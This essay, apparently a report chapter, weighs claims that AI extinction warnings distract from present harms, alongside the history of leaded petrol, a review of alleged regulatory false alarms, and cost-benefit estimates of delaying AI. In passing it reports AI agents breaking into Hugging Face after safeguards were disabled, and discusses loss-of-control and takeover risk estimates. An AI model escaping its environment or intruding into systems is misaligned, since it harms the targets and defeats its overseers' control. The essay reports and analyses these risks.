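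Most of the non-experimental evidence about attention dates from 2023. That year an AI governance analyst who was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics studied Google searches before, during and after the spring when the warnings became prominent. Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and most of the well-known critics stayed level or rose. The analyst also estimated the effect of interest in extinction on searches for each topic, controlling for general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in interest in extinction went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.

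The analyst admitted that this was weak evidence, since other events could have driven several kinds of search at once. Searches are also a poor measure of news coverage. If a reporter quotes Gebru in a story about extinction, more people will look her up, even if the story replaced one about biased software.

Grants to the critics' organisations grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. It also gave Gebru's research institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on present harms. But foundations plan grants months ahead, so some of the 2023 decisions may have predated the warnings.

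The people who warn of extinction have probably raised much more. Gary Marcus guesses that the total is close to a billion dollars, if not over. But that money was diverted from work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have funded such work. A donor who fears human extinction might instead have given to pandemic prevention, and little or nothing to research on hiring software. Nobody appears to have asked enough donors to know how they would otherwise have spent the money.

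Until recently, there was little academic research on AI and extinction. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 81 peer-reviewed papers that were mainly about AI and existential risk and met their other criteria. They judged many of the papers' claims bold and poorly supported, and found little in them about who owns and runs AI systems. A literature this small could hardly have crowded out research on bias and surveillance, but the search excluded the blogs and unreviewed papers where much of the writing on extinction appears.

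### What governments did after the 2023 statement

Officials began to talk about extinction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, points out that earlier government papers on AI risks dealt with documented problems and did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement to the European Parliament. Two months later Britain held an international summit on AI safety, where three of the four discussions of risk covered dangers related to catastrophe.

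Governments also kept working on present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The EU finished its AI Act, which regulates AI in hiring and other high-risk uses, after the warnings had become prominent. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other faked content in 2024, the year he vetoed SB 1047.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use several of these examples in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the most careful analysis of the distraction argument. They break the argument into claims that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate debate, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each claim, they ask whether the effect occurred, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract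 anyone from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may do little to prevent extinction, so a regulator who cares most about extinction might neglect it. Risto Uuk, the second author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves. The larger weakness is that examples of governments addressing both extinction risk and present harms do not show how much more they would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. The paper shows that the critics have not proved their case, but it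 does not show that the case is false.

### Future danger as cover for industry

Kayser-Bril thinks that companies benefit from talk of extinction whether or not it distracts the public. In December 1953 the heads of American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have found a new method, which is to draw attention to enormous future dangers. This makes present harms look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. Kayser-Bril notes that Elon Musk and other executives signed the pause letter in 2023 but did not pause their own work.

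The European part of this argument is weak. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the AI Act a few months after her speech, but gives no example. The Commission did not propose postponing the rules for high-risk uses until more than two years after the speech, and the reason it gave was that technical standards were unfinished. Bareis and colleagues also believe that the extinction agenda has shaped policy, but they attribute its rise in Washington partly to Marc Andreessen, who has attacked fears of extinction in print.

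Extinction warnings would also be an odd way to distract from present harms. As Swoboda and colleagues note, industries facing regulation, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks of their products. A company that says its product might kill everyone invites stricter rules, and most large companies did not support the ones California proposed in SB 1047. But a modest version of the argument is still plausible, because an executive can sincerely fear extinction and still find it a more comfortable subject than a lawsuit over biased software. Kayser-Bril also thinks executives are more likely to have noticed that the message worked than to have agreed on a secret plan.

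### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate, not fake. He thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

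Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. His post had 37 million views by the time Marcus reproduced it on 10 September. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that the estimate was "not unreasonable", and Coxon appeared on CNN.

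Hubinger's estimate was much higher than that of the typical expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament, who gave 3% for the whole period to 2100. He gave it as a personal view, and his post contained no calculation, so readers could not judge whether the evidence supported it. His remarks about Anthropic's plans are much better evidence, because he was describing his own area of work and the description did not flatter his employer.

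### Replies from Marcus, Ball and Mueller

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon, whom the CNN presenter had interviewed, against personal attacks and made a similar distinction. He thought Coxon could testify to what people inside the companies believed but was no authority on how the world would end. Marcus thinks machines will presumably become superintelligent at some point, but he complains that nobody has convincingly explained how such a machine would get from wanting power to killing everyone. He finds Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak on this point.

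Marcus's objection is a good reason to doubt estimates of extinction, because some people might survive even a terrible attack, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could kill a great many people. He expects AI to cause deaths, and a month after raising the objection he called for more regulation for that reason, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

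Marcus also argues that a decade of warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more after each new warning. He does not separate the effect of the warnings from that of better products, and Swoboda and colleagues make the same objection to the Nature editors' argument. His point about the companies' origins is stronger, since the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic gave the dangers of AI as a reason for starting them. If Marcus is right, the warnings have sped up what the warners fear, which would be a far more serious harm than distraction.

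In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and mainly blames journalists. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might kill everyone, he pointed to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and the interviewer did not press him. Ball would rather hear about fraud, sexual images of children, copyright breaches and political deepfakes. He cites Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, who thinks existential claims may obscure such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

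Ball also uses the Hugging Face incident to argue that talk of AI "going rogue" hides who is responsible. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a plainer explanation, that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. On her account, the incident was a company's security failure, and the remedy is proper security. Someone who fears extinction could want the same remedy and add that engineers will make mistakes with more capable systems too.

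In a longer essay that October, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball asked why Coxon's posts had such an effect when Bostrom and others had published the same warnings years before. He suggested that the posts appeared when unease about AI was already growing, and that journalists assume the people who build a technology must know best. He quoted Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Knowing how to train a language model does not make someone an expert on war, epidemics or the survival of societies.

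In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compares warnings of extinction from AI with earlier predictions of doom. He recalls that after the First World War a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and that in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought a nuclear world war was inevitable. Mueller thinks the people warning about AI are more cautious, because those who gave a 10% chance of extinction can claim to have been 90% right if everyone is still alive in ten years.

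Mueller's joke is accurate, because survival would hardly count against Hubinger. Suppose someone thinks the true ten-year risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, their confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to about 53%. Mueller's history is less persuasive. He lists only failed predictions, but nobody would be alive to list a correct prediction of extinction. Governments also spent decades trying to prevent nuclear war, and may have averted some of the disasters in his examples. Morgenthau was wrong to be so certain, but that does not show the danger was small.

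### Coverage of present harms after the resignation

Critics of extinction warnings soon wrote about present harms in many publications. On 14 September Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote about data centres and the use of AI in war. Ten days later Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) made a similar argument about war and health care. On 1 October Gebru, a guest on the news programme Democracy Now!, called AI companies' conduct "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to control their own regulation, and wanted them held liable under existing laws (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*).

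Futrelle (2026) drew the opposite lesson in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published the same day as Lennard's article. Futrelle told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Near the end of September, CBS News was still asking experts, in *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, whether to take the warnings seriously.

The critics' articles show that present harms did not disappear from the press, and the resignation probably gave the critics a larger audience. But most of these articles reply to the extinction story rather than investigate harms such as biased hiring software. Nobody appears to have counted the investigations published before and after 8 September, and the wave of break-ins that October would distort such a count.

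The episode may also have made people more cynical. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) calls the warnings "criti-hype", self-criticism that advertises a product's power. Jones believes that attacks on infrastructure and AI-designed biological weapons are real dangers, and worries that inflated claims make people suspect that any warning is publicity before a sale of shares. The tornado research gives only modest support for such a cry-wolf effect. It would reduce trust in people who warn about present harms only if the public does not distinguish them from the companies.

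The critics' best evidence comes from Congress, where the three main AI proposals, including the Sanders-Casar ban, are about advanced models and not mainly about discrimination, surveillance or working conditions. But hacking with AI was already harming people by December, so even these bills are partly about present harms. Nobody knows whether Congress would otherwise have spent the time on bias, and it had not passed a general AI law before Coxon became known.

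## Leaded petrol and the cost of false reassurance

Skeptics want strong evidence of harm before governments restrict a technology. From 1926, American officials held the critics of leaded petrol to almost the same standard. The critics were right, but it took them about fifty years to prove it.

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", the premature burning of fuel that wastes power. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive and kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising. Doctors already knew that lead was a cumulative poison. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets. The service's head, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, asked the companies whether they had considered this. Midgley replied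 that they had, though without experimental data, and that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect.

### The poisonings of 1924 and the conference of 1925

In late October 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985) reports that within five days, five of the 49 workers were dead and 35 were seriously ill. Reporters then found more than 300 earlier poisonings at a DuPont plant, which workers called "the House of the Butterflies" because their colleagues snatched at insects that were not there. Kovarik's *The Ethyl conflict & the media* counts at least 17 deaths among refinery workers. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol.

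The day after the fifth death, the US Bureau of Mines reported that animal experiments had found no danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the work, and the contract let the Ethyl Corporation approve any paper before publication. The editor of a leading journal of industrial medicine called the report inadequate.

Cumming brought the two sides together in Washington on 20 May 1925 for a conference that lasted less than seven hours. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save oil. The companies blamed the deaths on careless workers. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would spread so gradually that nearly every driver would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead, pointed out that a company could control conditions in a factory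 but nobody could control them across a whole country.

Neither side had good data on the risk to the public, so they argued about who should have to produce it. Some critics wanted leaded petrol off the market until somebody proved it was harmless, much as the Philippine court demanded of Golden Rice. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who worked for the Ethyl Corporation, proposed the reverse. He promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, sales would stop "from that moment", but he argued that nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion. Historians call this the Kehoe rule, which in practice meant treating leaded petrol as safe until its critics had proved harm.

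The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of seven experts investigated. The committee compared 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, some of whom used leaded petrol and some of whom did not. After seven months it found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided regulations controlled the petrol's distribution and use. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged Congress to fund further studies. *Ten myths about leaded gasoline* reports that many members privately thought their study "half baked".

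The false reassurance came from how others interpreted the committee's report, which itself stated what a seven-month study could not detect. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, notes that the press widely reported a clean bill of health. Sales resumed in June 1926, and the Public Health Service left further research to the industry, as Kehoe had advised.

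### Kehoe's laboratory and its critics

The industry built Kehoe a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013) reports that the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors funded and carried out every study of the additive for the next forty years. Needleman is not a neutral historian, because his own research later helped discredit Kehoe, but Kehoe himself boasted that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

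Kehoe found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and then in villagers in a remote part of Mexico. He concluded that lead was a natural part of the human body and harmless at ordinary levels. But the workers breathed the factory's air, and the villagers had lead in their food and utensils. Without an unexposed group, he could not know how much lead an unexposed person would have.

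Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began studying lead pollution because lead from his surroundings kept contaminating the rock samples he was using to find the age of the Earth. He went on to measure lead in deep-sea fish and in layers of Greenland ice. His 1965 paper estimated that the average American carried up to 100 times as much lead as people had before industry. Kehoe reviewed it and recommended publication because he expected other scientists to demolish it. Patterson's figure now looks too low. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts the pre-industrial level at 0.016 micrograms per decilitre of blood, while American children averaged 13.7 in 1976, more than 800 times as much.

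Patterson had shown that people were absorbing a great deal of lead, but not that it harmed them at those levels. In 1979 Needleman and his colleagues published a study of lead in milk teeth from more than 2,000 children. Teeth store lead for years, whereas blood mostly reflects recent exposure. None of the children had symptoms of poisoning, but those with more lead had lower IQ scores, by about five points on average.

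The industry dismissed a loss of five IQ points as small. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if a whole population lost five points, the share scoring below 70 would rise from 2.3% to 4.8%, and the share above 130 would fall from 2.3% to 1%. A fairer objection was that children with more lead often grow up poorer, which can also lower test scores. No single study could settle this, but a 1990 analysis of twelve later studies supported Needleman, according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*.

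### The end of leaded petrol and the damage it did

Leaded petrol began to disappear before Needleman published. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but are ruined by lead. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered further cuts in lead to protect health, and the industry sued. An appeals court upheld the order in 1976. Contrary to Kehoe's rule, it held that action under the Clean Air Act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm".

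Between 1976 and 1980 refiners halved the lead they put in petrol, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. The United States completed its phase-out in 1995. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021 (ZME Science, 2022). Some light aircraft still burn leaded fuel, the subject of *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*.

The best-known estimate of the damage is by McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, published in PNAS. They combined children's blood lead measurements with records of leaded petrol use and population statistics to estimate the childhood exposure of every American alive in 2015 (Duke Today, *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health*, 2024). They calculated that this exposure had lowered IQs by a total of 824 million points,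 or about 2.6 per person. More than 170 million people had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre as young children.

The total is less exact than it looks. National surveys of blood lead began only in 1976, so the researchers had to infer older people's exposure largely from petrol sales. Some of the lead in people's blood also came from paint and pipes. The conversion to IQ points comes from observational studies, which could not assign children to different doses. Even half that total, though, would be an enormous loss.

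In 2002 economists estimated that the fall in children's blood lead since the 1970s was worth at least $100 billion for each year's births, mainly through higher earnings. This estimate allows a rough break-even calculation for the EPA's order. Suppose petrol accounted for half of this gain, so L is $50 billion a year, and the order removed the whole risk (e = 1). The EPA expected the order to waste 30,000 barrels of oil a day, which at the 1974 price of about $12 a barrel would cost roughly $0.5 billion a year in 2000 dollars. The break-even probability is then 1%. The industry advertised a figure of a million barrels a day, which would cost about $15 billion a year and raise the break-even probability to 30%.

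Both calculations leave out the cost of refitting refineries. Nobody in 1973 knew L, but by then Patterson had shown how much lead people carried, and doctors had known for decades that larger doses damaged children's brains. On that evidence, a 1% chance of harm was easy to defend, and a 30% chance probably was too.

### Why Kehoe's rule failed

Kehoe's rule worked fairly well for the workers, who fell ill within days. Newspapers reported the illnesses, and the Ethyl Corporation tightened its safety measures. Lead in street air harmed almost everyone, but slowly, lowering IQ by a few points over years, so no doctor could point to a particular patient it had poisoned. Researchers had almost no unexposed people to use as a comparison. A survey in the late 1970s found that 99.8% of young American children had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood.

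The people who had to prove harm lacked the means to do it. The industry had a laboratory, while the Public Health Service had declined to pay for the studies its own committee wanted. Scientists who pressed the question could lose their funding. Henderson's contracts with the Bureau of Mines and Standard Oil ended after he criticised the Bureau's arrangement with General Motors. Patterson lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute after 1965. Nriagu, drawing on the historian Alan Loeb, points out that the rule suited the Ethyl Corporation whether or not lead was harmful. If it was harmless, the company had been right, and if it was harmful, the public would bear the harm during the decades that proof would take.

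Kehoe's promise to stop sales had no deadline, and he did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would decide. The terms of Japan's HPV vaccine suspension were just as vague. Leaded petrol sales and the vaccine suspension both continued long after the evidence had turned against them.

The rule also left out the alternatives to lead. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol, and had praised the blend for running without knock. After General Motors invested in lead, he and his superior told the public that no other additive would do. Alcohol was more expensive, but Cumming's conference had no time to discuss how much switching to it would have cost.

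A high standard of proof is easier to defend when someone independent is funding the search for that proof. The 1926 committee asked for public money for such research and did not get it.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Leaded petrol is only one case, so it is weak evidence of how often false reassurance occurs compared with false alarms. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains only warnings that people ignored and that proved right. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable.

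In the second volume, from 2013, Hansen and Tickner try to fill the gap with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which summarises a review they first published with Krayer von Krauss in 2007 as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. By searching books and articles and interviewing experts, the reviewers found 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

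| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had ignored other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would add another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four cases were the warning labels on saccharin, the US government's response to a maize disease that did not return on a large scale, its long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and its 1976 swine flu campaign. The swine flu campaign did the most harm. After an outbreak at an army base killed one soldier, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the campaign over reports of a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases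 of the disease, including six deaths. The swine flu epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have avoided most of the harm.

Hansen and Tickner think Ford's decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time. They judge false alarms by how the evidence turned out, so some of the four they identify may have been reasonable warnings when regulators acted.

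The review concludes that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Its cases cannot support that conclusion, because most of the 88 come from four works by critics of regulation. The count therefore measures how often those critics were right, not how often regulators were wrong. Estimating the rate of false alarms would require a sample of all precautionary rules, including those nobody complained about. The agency's first volume has the opposite bias, because its editors chose warnings they already knew were correct.

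The verdicts are also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the reviewers called highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Some of the labels look doubtful. Monosodium glutamate, a flavouring, is listed as a real risk, although American food regulators class it as generally safe. Genetically modified organisms are listed as uncertain, although the European Commission had reviewed engineered crops favourably three years earlier. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently. If all 32 uncertain risks proved harmless, and regulators had acted on each, false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or from 5% of the list to 41%.

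A deeper problem is that the reviewers asked whether a risk existed, not whether the precaution did more good than harm. Nuclear accidents are a real risk, so the review does not count a needless reactor closure as a false alarm, even if coal smoke then kills more people than the reactor would have. The definition also excludes alarms that frightened the public without leading to any new rule, such as the MMR scare, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine.

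The count of these costs leaves out almost all the benefits that never arrived. Hansen and Tickner describe the costs of the four false alarms as mainly economic, and they suggest that some of the alarms encouraged innovation, as when doubts about saccharin made room for other sweeteners. But they found no complete estimate of the harm caused by the long delay in food irradiation, through food poisoning or otherwise. Products that developers abandon because approval is too expensive, such as new crops, are even harder to count, because little is written about them.

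There are also reasons to expect missed warnings to be common. By convention, scientists try hardest to avoid reporting an effect that does not exist. Shrader-Frechette argues in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences* that this convention suits pure science but not research that affects people's welfare. Hansen and Tickner add that companies have recruited scientists to cast doubt on evidence of harm, which is consistent with the history of lead.

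The balance probably depends on who needs permission. Doubt about safety kept leaded petrol on the market because companies could sell it without anyone's approval, but it keeps engineered crops off the market because plant breeders need approval. Researchers could test this by applying the same standard to an agency's decisions on every product it considered in a given decade, whether or not it restricted the product, but nobody appears to have done so.

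## How the cases compare

The table covers ten cases in which people warned of a harm. It leaves out leaded petrol, where officials made the opposite error and accepted a false reassurance.

| Case | Warning | Precaution | How long it lasted | Could people undo it? | Measured cost | Did the warning prove right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | More reactor accidents | Closing or idling reactors | Japan: 15 of 54 restarted by 2026. Germany: permanent | Japan: slowly. Germany: not so far | Roughly 4,500 deaths in Japan in four years; €3–8 billion a year in Germany | Accidents are real, but Fukushima showed little about German reactors |
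| Golden Rice | Harm to health or nature | Separate approvals, then a Philippine ban | Ban since April 2024 | Yes, but not the lost years | About 204,000 healthy life-years per year of delay in India, once a good variety exists | No sign of it |
| HPV vaccine, Japan | Pain and movement disorders | Suspended recommendation | Almost nine years | Partly; late doses protect less | 5,000–5,700 projected deaths from the whole fall in vaccination | Almost certainly not |
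| Recombinant DNA | Escaped germs | Pause, then graded rules | Seven months; rules relaxed from 1978 | Yes | Perhaps a year's delay to insulin | No, for ordinary experiments |
| Y2K | Computer failures | Checks and repairs | Until 2000 | No, the money was spent | Up to $500 billion | Yes for old financial programs, no for most chips |
| Tornadoes | A tornado nearby | Taking shelter | Under an hour | Yes | About $2 billion of time a year on false alarms | One time in four |
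| GPT-2 and Mythos | Misuse | Limited release | Nine months; about five months | Yes | Unmeasured, probably small for GPT-2 | GPT-2: barely. Mythos: partly |
| AI pause proposals | Loss of control, extinction | Pause or ban | Never adopted | A pause, yes; a ban, with difficulty | Almost none so far | Unknown |
| SB 1047 | AI-aided catastrophe | Safety duties | Vetoed | Mostly | Almost none | Unknown; hacking has increased |
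| 2023 extinction statement | Extinction | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | No clear loss of attention to present harms | Unknown |

The reactor closures and the HPV vaccine suspension caused the most deaths, and neither had an end date. The recombinant DNA precautions, which scientists kept short, graded and tied to new results, did far less harm.

A precaution can be a large burden even if it has an end date. The Y2K work had a known end date but still cost more money than anything else in the table, partly because people checked household devices that could have waited. A tornado warning is over within the hour, but the burden of false warnings adds up because there are so many.

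The recombinant DNA pause also did little harm because people did not yet depend on gene splicing. In 1974 nobody was taking a medicine made that way, whereas Japanese families were heating their homes with nuclear electricity in 2011. By the same logic, restricting AI models that people already use does more harm than delaying models that nobody has built. These patterns are only suggestive, because ten cases that people happened to argue about are not a fair sample of precautions.

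Lost benefits are hard to see. Economists could estimate the deaths from Japan's reactor shutdown only because electricity prices rose at different rates in different regions. For most of the AI cases, nobody has tried to measure what people lost, though the losses may be large. But the harm from false reassurance can be just as hard to see. For example, no family could have noticed the IQ points its children lost to leaded petrol.

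Some people also reached a verdict too soon. One writer judged the Y2K repairs worthwhile within a week of the new year. In 1926 the press took a seven-month study of leaded petrol as proof that the fuel was safe. In October 2026, two weeks before the wave of break-ins, Nathan Lambert thought the Mythos warnings were failing. How long to wait depends on how fast the harm would appear. An hour is enough to judge a tornado warning, but most of the cancers from Japan's vaccine suspension will not appear for decades.

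### What a year's delay would cost in lives

A rough calculation shows what a delay to AI would have to achieve. About 62 million people die each year, out of some 8.2 billion. Suppose AI would end all these deaths. A year's delay would then cost 62 million lives, while extinction would cost 8.2 billion. If the delay lowers the risk of extinction by d, it saves d × 8.2 billion lives on average, so it breaks even when

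d = 62 million / 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points.

If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay breaks even at about 0.08 points.

How hard that is to achieve depends on the size of the risk. The next table applies the calculation to three estimates of extinction risk. Two are the medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament, and the third is the 10% that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave as a minimum.

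| Risk of extinction | Share of the risk a year's delay must remove if AI would end all deaths | Share if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | More than all of it | 20% |
| 3% (AI experts) | 25% | 2.5% |
| 10% (Hubinger) | 8% | 0.8% |

Superforecasters who expected AI to end all deaths should therefore oppose a year's delay, however well people used the time. Those who expected it to prevent a tenth of deaths might support one. The comparison is rough, because the tournament's figures cover the years to 2100 and Hubinger's figure covers only ten years.

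Counting lives also gives the death of a 90-year-old the same weight as the death of a child. If AI gave each person it saved ten more years, a year's delay would lose 620 million years of life. Extinction would take about 40 years from each person alive, or 328 billion in all, so the delay would need to lower the risk of extinction by only about 0.19 percentage points to break even. But if AI gave everyone the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model, extinction would also take 1,400 years from each person, and the break-even reduction would return to 0.76 points.

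The calculation leaves out future people too. Bostrom's 2003 estimate, which counts them, implies that a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one chance in a billion.

### Whether delay lowers the risk

The most important omission is that delay may not lower the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a leading AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger systems and safety research. Some of the danger in the model builds up with every month that a powerful system is in use. The rest comes with each advance to a stronger system, however long the advance takes. Slowing down adds months of use without removing any of the advances, so in this model a slowdown without useful safety research increases the danger.

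Gan's numerical scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that there is a 75% chance of people permanently losing control of AI during an 18-month sprint. The sprint runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. If a regulator capped the risk at about 1% a month and promised that no milestone would arrive more than a year late, safety research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times, because the final system would otherwise be about 57 times over the cap. Even if the company building the AI used all its computing power for safety research, this would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company could not meet both limits.

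In this scenario, a company can do well by working only on safety at first and then following its original schedule after a delay. Its computing power keeps growing, so it can do the originally planned research with a smaller share of that power and use the rest for safety. The total risk falls from 75% to 8%, a drop nearly ninety times as large as the 0.76 points above. But the 75% and the productivity of safety research are assumptions, and losing control of AI need not mean extinction. The scenario shows that delay could be extremely valuable if safety research works, but it isn't evidence that the research does work.

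### The estimates of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the widest recent survey of expert opinion. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in up to three rounds. For each of 24 risks in their areas of knowledge, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and again assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective safety measures.

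| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Reckless competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

The experts estimated that, if nothing changed, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with the pragmatic measures, they put no risk below 5%. These figures cannot be added together, because one disaster could count under several of the risks.

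The estimates also cover harms far short of extinction. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or privacy. The Fukushima accident would meet the financial threshold, since the Japanese government expected it to cost close to $200 billion. Forecasters in earlier tournaments, using stricter definitions that required as many as 800 million deaths, gave chances of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

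The experts may also have been unusually worried, because some had volunteered, all specialised in AI risk, and each rated the dangers they knew best. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates on forecasting platforms are within a factor of ten of the experts', but a 2% risk is also within a factor of ten of a 20% one.

Suppose that pragmatic measures cut the chance of a catastrophe by ten percentage points, as the experts estimated for dangerous capabilities, and that the catastrophe would kill a million people. The measures would save 100,000 lives on average. That would justify inexpensive safety measures, but not halting AI for a year if AI would have prevented even one in 600 of that year's deaths worldwide. The same reduction in risk would justify that halt if the catastrophe would kill a hundred million people. Saeri and colleagues call for urgent action, but they did not ask which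 measures work or what they cost.

### Whether extinction outweighs everything else

People who give extinction special weight point out that after any other mistake, somebody is left to correct it. Japan, for example, resumed recommending the HPV vaccine, although too late for some women. Price thinks that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that this rule is already familiar from aviation and zoo-keeping.

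In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. AI might never become extremely powerful because of scientific barriers, or because people ban the research. If it does become extremely powerful, its goals might still be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has an even chance of failing once those before it have failed, the risk of doom is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. To get the risk below 0.1%, someone would have to think each was more than 82% likely to succeed. The argument puts some burden of proof on those confident of survival.

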